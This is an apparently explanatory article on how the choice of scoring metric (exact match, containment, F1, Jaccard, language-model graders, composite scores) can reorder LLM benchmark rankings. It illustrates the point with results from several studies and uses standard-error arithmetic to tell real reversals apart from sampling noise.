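Containment accepted between 70% and 82% as many answers as human judges did, depending on the model. Because the shortfall was similar for every model, the only change in the ranking was that Mistral 7B chat and Llama-2 13B chat swapped places. For exact match, the figure ranged from less than 1% to 83%. Exact match ranked Llama-2 7B base well ahead of Llama-2 70B chat, although the judges had rated the 70B chat model clearly better, and it moved GPT-4 Turbo from first place to third.

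Thakur and colleagues measured how closely each method's ranking of the models matched the human ranking, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over random subsets of six models, the correlation was 0.99 for containment and 0.67 for exact match. Over all nine models, it was 0.98 and 0.78. But containment agreed with people less well on individual answers, with a Scott's π of only 0.64. Llama-3 70B, used as a grader, agreed with people much more (0.88) but had a lower rank correlation (0.93). It scored Llama-2 70B chat one answer above Llama-2 13B base, while people scored it two answers below. When models are this close, a slightly lower rank correlation means very little.

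In the table, exact match accepted nine more of Mistral 7B base's answers than containment did. An answer that matches exactly also passes containment if both rules normalise the text in the same way, so the two scorers must have processed the text differently.

Exact match can also exaggerate a difference without reversing it. Human judges favored the base version in all four pairs of base and chat models, so longer answers don't fully explain the chat models' lower scores. But for Llama-2 13B, the base version led by 65 answers under human judgment and by 223 under exact match.

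Kate and colleagues also found that exact match penalized some methods more than others. Thirteen of their 15 models scored higher on exact match when they wrote a program to process the data than when they answered directly. Some of that advantage probably came from formatting, since direct answers more often contained extra text. Formatting can't explain all of it, because every model was more accurate with a program on questions that required filtering or combining data, while ten did better with direct answers on simple lookups.

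### A legal benchmark under three matching rules

In *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain*, El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues (2024) asked eight small open models 8,920 questions about court cases and legislation, such as who wrote a majority opinion. They compared exact match with a single name, exact match with a list of aliases, and containment of any alias. The models could abstain by replying "I don't know", and precision is the share of the remaining answers that were right. The next table shows results for prompts with five sample answers. The last column counts abstentions as failures.

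| Model | Precision, exact match | Precision, aliases | Precision, containment | Abstained | Right by containment, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaulLM | 35.6% | 73.2% | 81.2% | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| Phi-3 | 34.4% | 49.4% | 62.6% | 33.5% | 41.6% |
| RecurrentGemma 2B | 33.6% | 45.8% | 50.8% | 12.6% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 32.1% | 58.2% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 25.0% | 45.3% | 65.8% | 30.5% | 45.8% |
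| Gemma 2B | 21.8% | 48.4% | 52.4% | 21.2% | 41.3% |
| Llama-2 7B | 18.9% | 40.4% | 47.2% | 83.2% | 7.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.1% | 11.1% | 63.0% | 5.8% | 59.4% |

Mistral rose from last place under exact match to third under containment. Aliases helped it very little, so its main problem was extra words around the name. SaulLM's precision doubled with aliases and rose only another 8 points with containment, so its main problem was using a different form of the name. Adding only aliases to exact match would have scored SaulLM fairly but left Mistral in last place.

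Mistral's third place may be too high, however, because its long answers had more chances to contain a reference by accident. One of the paper's examples is a wrong answer that says a case applies to "the state of Louisiana, United States", when the reference is "United States". More than a third of the questions ask about jurisdiction, where accidental matches like this can easily happen. The researchers inspected such cases and wrote extra rules to catch them, but they didn't measure how many the rules missed.

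SaulLM is Mistral with additional training on legal texts, so the table also helps show whether that training worked. The training raised precision by about 28 points under exact match, 62 with aliases and 18 under containment. But SaulLM abstained much more often, and when abstentions count as failures, Mistral is ahead by more than 10 points. Without the instruction to abstain when unsure, both models answered almost every question, and SaulLM scored 62.9% to Mistral's 60.0%. Legal training seems to have made the model much more selective about which questions it answers but only slightly more knowledgeable, which precision alone would not show.

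### Metrics that value errors differently

Rankings can change even if the scorer recognises every right item, because metrics give different amounts of credit for the same partly right answer. Suppose three models answer the same two questions, and each reference answer has five items. Model A gets one list perfect and the other completely wrong. Model B gets three items right on each question and adds two wrong ones. Model C lists all five correct items on each question, along with six wrong ones.

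| Model | Mean F1 | Mean Jaccard | Exact-set accuracy | Share of answers that contain every reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0% | 0% |
| C | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0% | 100% |

Model B beats model A on F1 but loses on Jaccard because the scores are averaged over questions. Both metrics always rank two answers to the same question in the same order. The Jaccard score for a question equals F/(2 − F), where F is its F1 score, and it rises faster as F increases. Raising F1 from 0.6 to 1 adds 0.57 to the Jaccard score, while lowering it from 0.6 to 0 subtracts only 0.43. So if two models have the same average F1, the one whose scores vary more across questions tends to have the higher average Jaccard score.

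Switching from F1 to Jaccard can reorder two models only if their mean F1 scores are close enough. If a model's mean F1 is M, its mean Jaccard score is between M/(2 − M) and M. A model with a mean F1 of 0.60 therefore has a mean Jaccard score between 0.43 and 0.60, and a model with a mean F1 under 0.43 can't overtake it under Jaccard. The range is narrower near the top of the scale. For a mean F1 of 0.95, it runs from 0.90 to 0.95, so only models with very similar F1 scores can change places.

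Exact-set accuracy and containment can differ from F1 by much more. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (Scales, Schärli and Bousquet, 2025) compared 18 ways of answering 100 questions with sets as answers, such as action comedies from Taiwan. The answers came from a text collection covering 328 subjects. The models identified each item by a document number, which a program converted to a standard name, so aliases couldn't affect the scores. Containment here required every reference item to appear but didn't penalize extra ones.

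With Gemini 1.5 Flash, a different method scored highest on each of three metrics.

| Method | Containment | F1 | Exact-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each of the 40 retrieved subjects separately | **0.94** | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| The same, but reason in writing first | 0.69 | **0.79** | 0.46 |
| Read the 40 together, reason in writing, then list answers with evidence | 0.54 | 0.76 | **0.47** |

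The method that scored highest on containment had a recall of 0.98 but a precision of only 0.55. It might suit someone who plans to check every item, but for anyone who needs a finished list, it was one of the worst of the methods that searched for documents first.

The choice of metric also reverses the ranking of two models in these results. Using the same method as the containment winner, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.80 on containment, 0.78 on F1 and 0.47 on exact-set accuracy. Flash, the smaller and weaker model, scored 14 points higher than Pro on containment but 18 points lower on exact-set accuracy. Flash accepted more subjects, both right and wrong, and only containment does not penalize the wrong ones.

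### When the references change too

Scales and colleagues first had to correct the benchmark's reference answers. They collected the original answers and everything their methods proposed, then checked each item against the documents and the web. They labelled each item a match, not a match or debatable, and ignored debatable items in both the reference answers and the methods' answers when scoring.

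An earlier study, using the old references, reported containment scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro of 0.28 with the whole collection in its prompt and 0.35 with a search step. Scales and colleagues tested their own versions of these two methods against the new references and got 0.50 and 0.55. They conclude that at least a third of the earlier "errors" came from wrong or debatable references. Their versions differed slightly from the originals, for instance in how they joined passages from the same page, so the new references may not explain the whole increase.

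The method with a search step stayed ahead, and its lead shrank only from 7 points to 5. Mistakes in the references had hurt both methods about equally, as would a scorer with the same error rates for every model. Reference mistakes don't always affect systems equally, since a reference list that omits obscure items does the most harm to the systems that find them.

### Comparisons in which the order held

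Partial credit made little difference to the ranking of models on EgoGears, a benchmark of questions about first-person videos. Tan and colleagues used both exact-set accuracy and average Jaccard, which gives partial credit. Scores were higher under Jaccard, by a median of 9.2 points on questions about one video and 18.3 points on questions about several. But the rank correlation between the two metrics was at least 0.98 for both types of question, across 29 and 31 combinations of model and settings respectively.

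The results are this stable partly because the prompt specified how many options to select. If a question has n correct options and the model selects n, of which s are correct, its Jaccard score is s/(2n − s). Models that follow the instruction all select the same number of options, so none can gain or lose by listing more than the others. This removes the main reason for the split in QUEST-LOFT. Results could be much less stable on a benchmark that doesn't specify the number.

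Two metrics can also have a high rank correlation and still order the top models differently. Exact-set accuracy on the single-video questions ranged from about 20% to 69%, so any reasonable metric would rank the weakest models well below the strongest. Two Qwen3.5 models tied for first with 68.6%, just ahead of Gemma-4-31B with 68.4%. By Jaccard, Gemma was first with 74.4%, and the Qwen models had 74.1% and 73.1%. The 0.2-point gap in exact-set accuracy is about one question out of 567, so the data don't show which of the three is best under either metric.

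Changing the metric is least likely to change the ranking when the models' scores are far apart. In Zhang and colleagues' study of questions about buying homes, the four models ranked in the same order under exact match and a language-model grader. The closest two were 2.8 points apart by exact match, and switching to the grader changed each score by much less than that.

Testing graders on a single model's answers can't show whether they favour some models over others. To see whether a smaller grader would do, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had three graders rescore all 9,045 ListQA answers from one model. The graders largely agreed about which answers were better, with rank correlations above 0.96, and their scores for a question differed by at most 2.4 points on average. A difference of that size could still change the ranking of models, because the five best models without reasoning were within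 2.8 points of each other. If a new grader lowered only the leader's score by 2.4 points, the leader would fall to third.

A metric can raise models' scores with or without changing their ranking. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) used three graders to review answers that had failed exact match on four reading datasets. All three produced higher scores than exact match and F1. Reviewing only the failures can't lower a model's exact-match score, so whether the ranking changes depends on how much each model gains.

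### Composite scores

Many benchmarks combine scores on several kinds of question into one number, and the method they use can decide which model ranks first. Tan and colleagues' single-video questions include 325 with one correct option and 242 with several. The next table compares two models with almost equal overall scores. The last column corrects the score on each kind of question for guessing before averaging, assuming that guessing scores 20% on questions with one correct option and 5% on the others.

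| Model | One correct option | Several correct options | All questions pooled | Average of the two kinds | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answering directly | 60.3% | 40.1% | 51.7% | 50.2% | 43.7% |
| GLM-4.6V, reasoning first | 51.4% | 50.8% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 43.7% |

Qwen leads if every question counts equally, GLM leads if the two kinds of question count equally, and they tie after the correction. These overall differences are too small to mean anything. The differences within each kind of question, about 9 and 11 points, are much more useful to someone choosing between the models.

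The correction for guessing multiplies the weight of yes/no questions by 2 and of four-option questions by 1.33, and leaves the weight of free-text questions unchanged. This makes up for the narrower range of useful scores on yes/no questions, but it also magnifies random error. For a model that gets 75 of 100 yes/no questions right, the standard error is 4.3 points before correction and 8.7 after it. The correction may therefore make a composite with a short yes/no section fairer on average but less reliable in any one comparison.

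Chance levels also matter when comparing a model's results on different kinds of question. InternVL3.5-241B scored 40.2% on Tan and colleagues' questions that explicitly compared different recordings, where random selection would get 12.6%. It scored 12.2% on one group of questions about several clips from the same recording, where random selection would get 1.8%. Correcting for chance lowers the scores to 31.6% and 10.6% and narrows the gap between them from 28 points to 21.

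One component of a composite score can also dominate the ranking because it varies more between models. ListQA reports one score for content (F1 based on a grader's marks) and another for using the right list format. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked second of 31 models on format, with 82.2%, and sixteenth on content, with 18.9%. Nova Premier scored 60.7% on format and 31.6% on content. Averaging the two scores would put Qwen ahead, 50.6% to 46.2%, although Nova Premier was much better at naming the right items. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran avoid this by reporting the two scores separately.

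Finally, a combined score may seem robust to the choice of grader because part of it can't change. Oh and colleagues had another grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, re-mark 11 models' answers in Omni-Persona, their test about identifying people. The models' ranking by combined score stayed much the same, but their ranking on answerable questions alone was more sensitive to the choice of grader. Almost half of the questions are unanswerable, and a keyword search scores those regardless of the grader, so the combined score hid some of the graders' disagreement about the rest.

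### Separating reversals from sampling error

When two metrics rank a pair of models differently, the reversal is convincing only if each model's lead is larger than chance would normally produce. If both models answer the same questions, only those that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap. If model A alone is right on b questions and model B alone on c, A leads by b − c answers, with a standard error of about √(b + c). In Thakur and colleagues' study, people accepted 291 answers from Llama-2 13B base and 287 from Mistral 7B base. If exactly one of the two was right on 60 questions, the 95% margin of error would be about 15 answers, so a lead of four would not show that either model is better.

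Published tables rarely include b and c, but the totals limit how large they can be. Human judges marked Llama-2 70B chat wrong on 111 questions and Llama-2 7B base wrong on 150. At most 261 questions could therefore have one model right and the other wrong, so the standard error of the difference is at most about 16. The chat model's lead of 39 answers is at least 2.4 standard errors. Under exact match, the base model leads by 42 answers, or at least 2.3 standard errors by the same calculation. Chance is unlikely to explain either lead, so exact match really did reverse the ranking of these two models.

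On QUEST-LOFT, the winners on F1 and exact-set accuracy led the next-best methods by only 0.01, and with 100 questions a rerun could easily produce different winners. The containment winner's weakness on exact-set accuracy is much clearer. It beat the exact-set winner by 40 questions on containment but lost to it by 18 on exact-set accuracy, a gap of at least 2.1 standard errors. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure suggests, because the comparison uses two methods out of 18 that were chosen because they came first.

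Mistral's rise in the legal study was certainly real, because each score was based on thousands of answers, but its exact rank was uncertain. Under containment, it was 0.4 points ahead of Phi-3 and Llama-3, and its own score had a margin of error of about 1 point, so it could have been third, fourth or fifth. In DeepSearchQA, GPT-5 High Reasoning leads Gemini 3 Pro Preview on strict success and trails it on F1, but Gupta and colleagues' margins of error for strict success overlap.

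Sometimes model rankings change because the questions are different. On the ListQA answers that people marked by hand, Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 with both human and automatic marks. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.4 led by 36.5% to 35.0%. Comparing the human marks with the full results would wrongly suggest that the automatic scorer had reversed the two models. Similarly, when Chandak and colleagues replaced multiple choice with answer matching and model rankings changed, they had changed both the task and the scorer.

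If two metrics rank models differently and sampling error doesn't explain it, hand marking can show whether one metric marks some models' answers more strictly than others'. For this reason, Collot and colleagues recommend including answers from several models in the hand-marked sample. Fifty right answers from each model are enough to detect a large difference. If a metric accepted 60% of one model's right answers and 95% of another's, the two rates would be more than four standard errors apart. Distinguishing 90% from 95% would take about 210 right answers from each model, and a difference of that size can still change the score of a model that gets 70% of questions right by 3.5 points.
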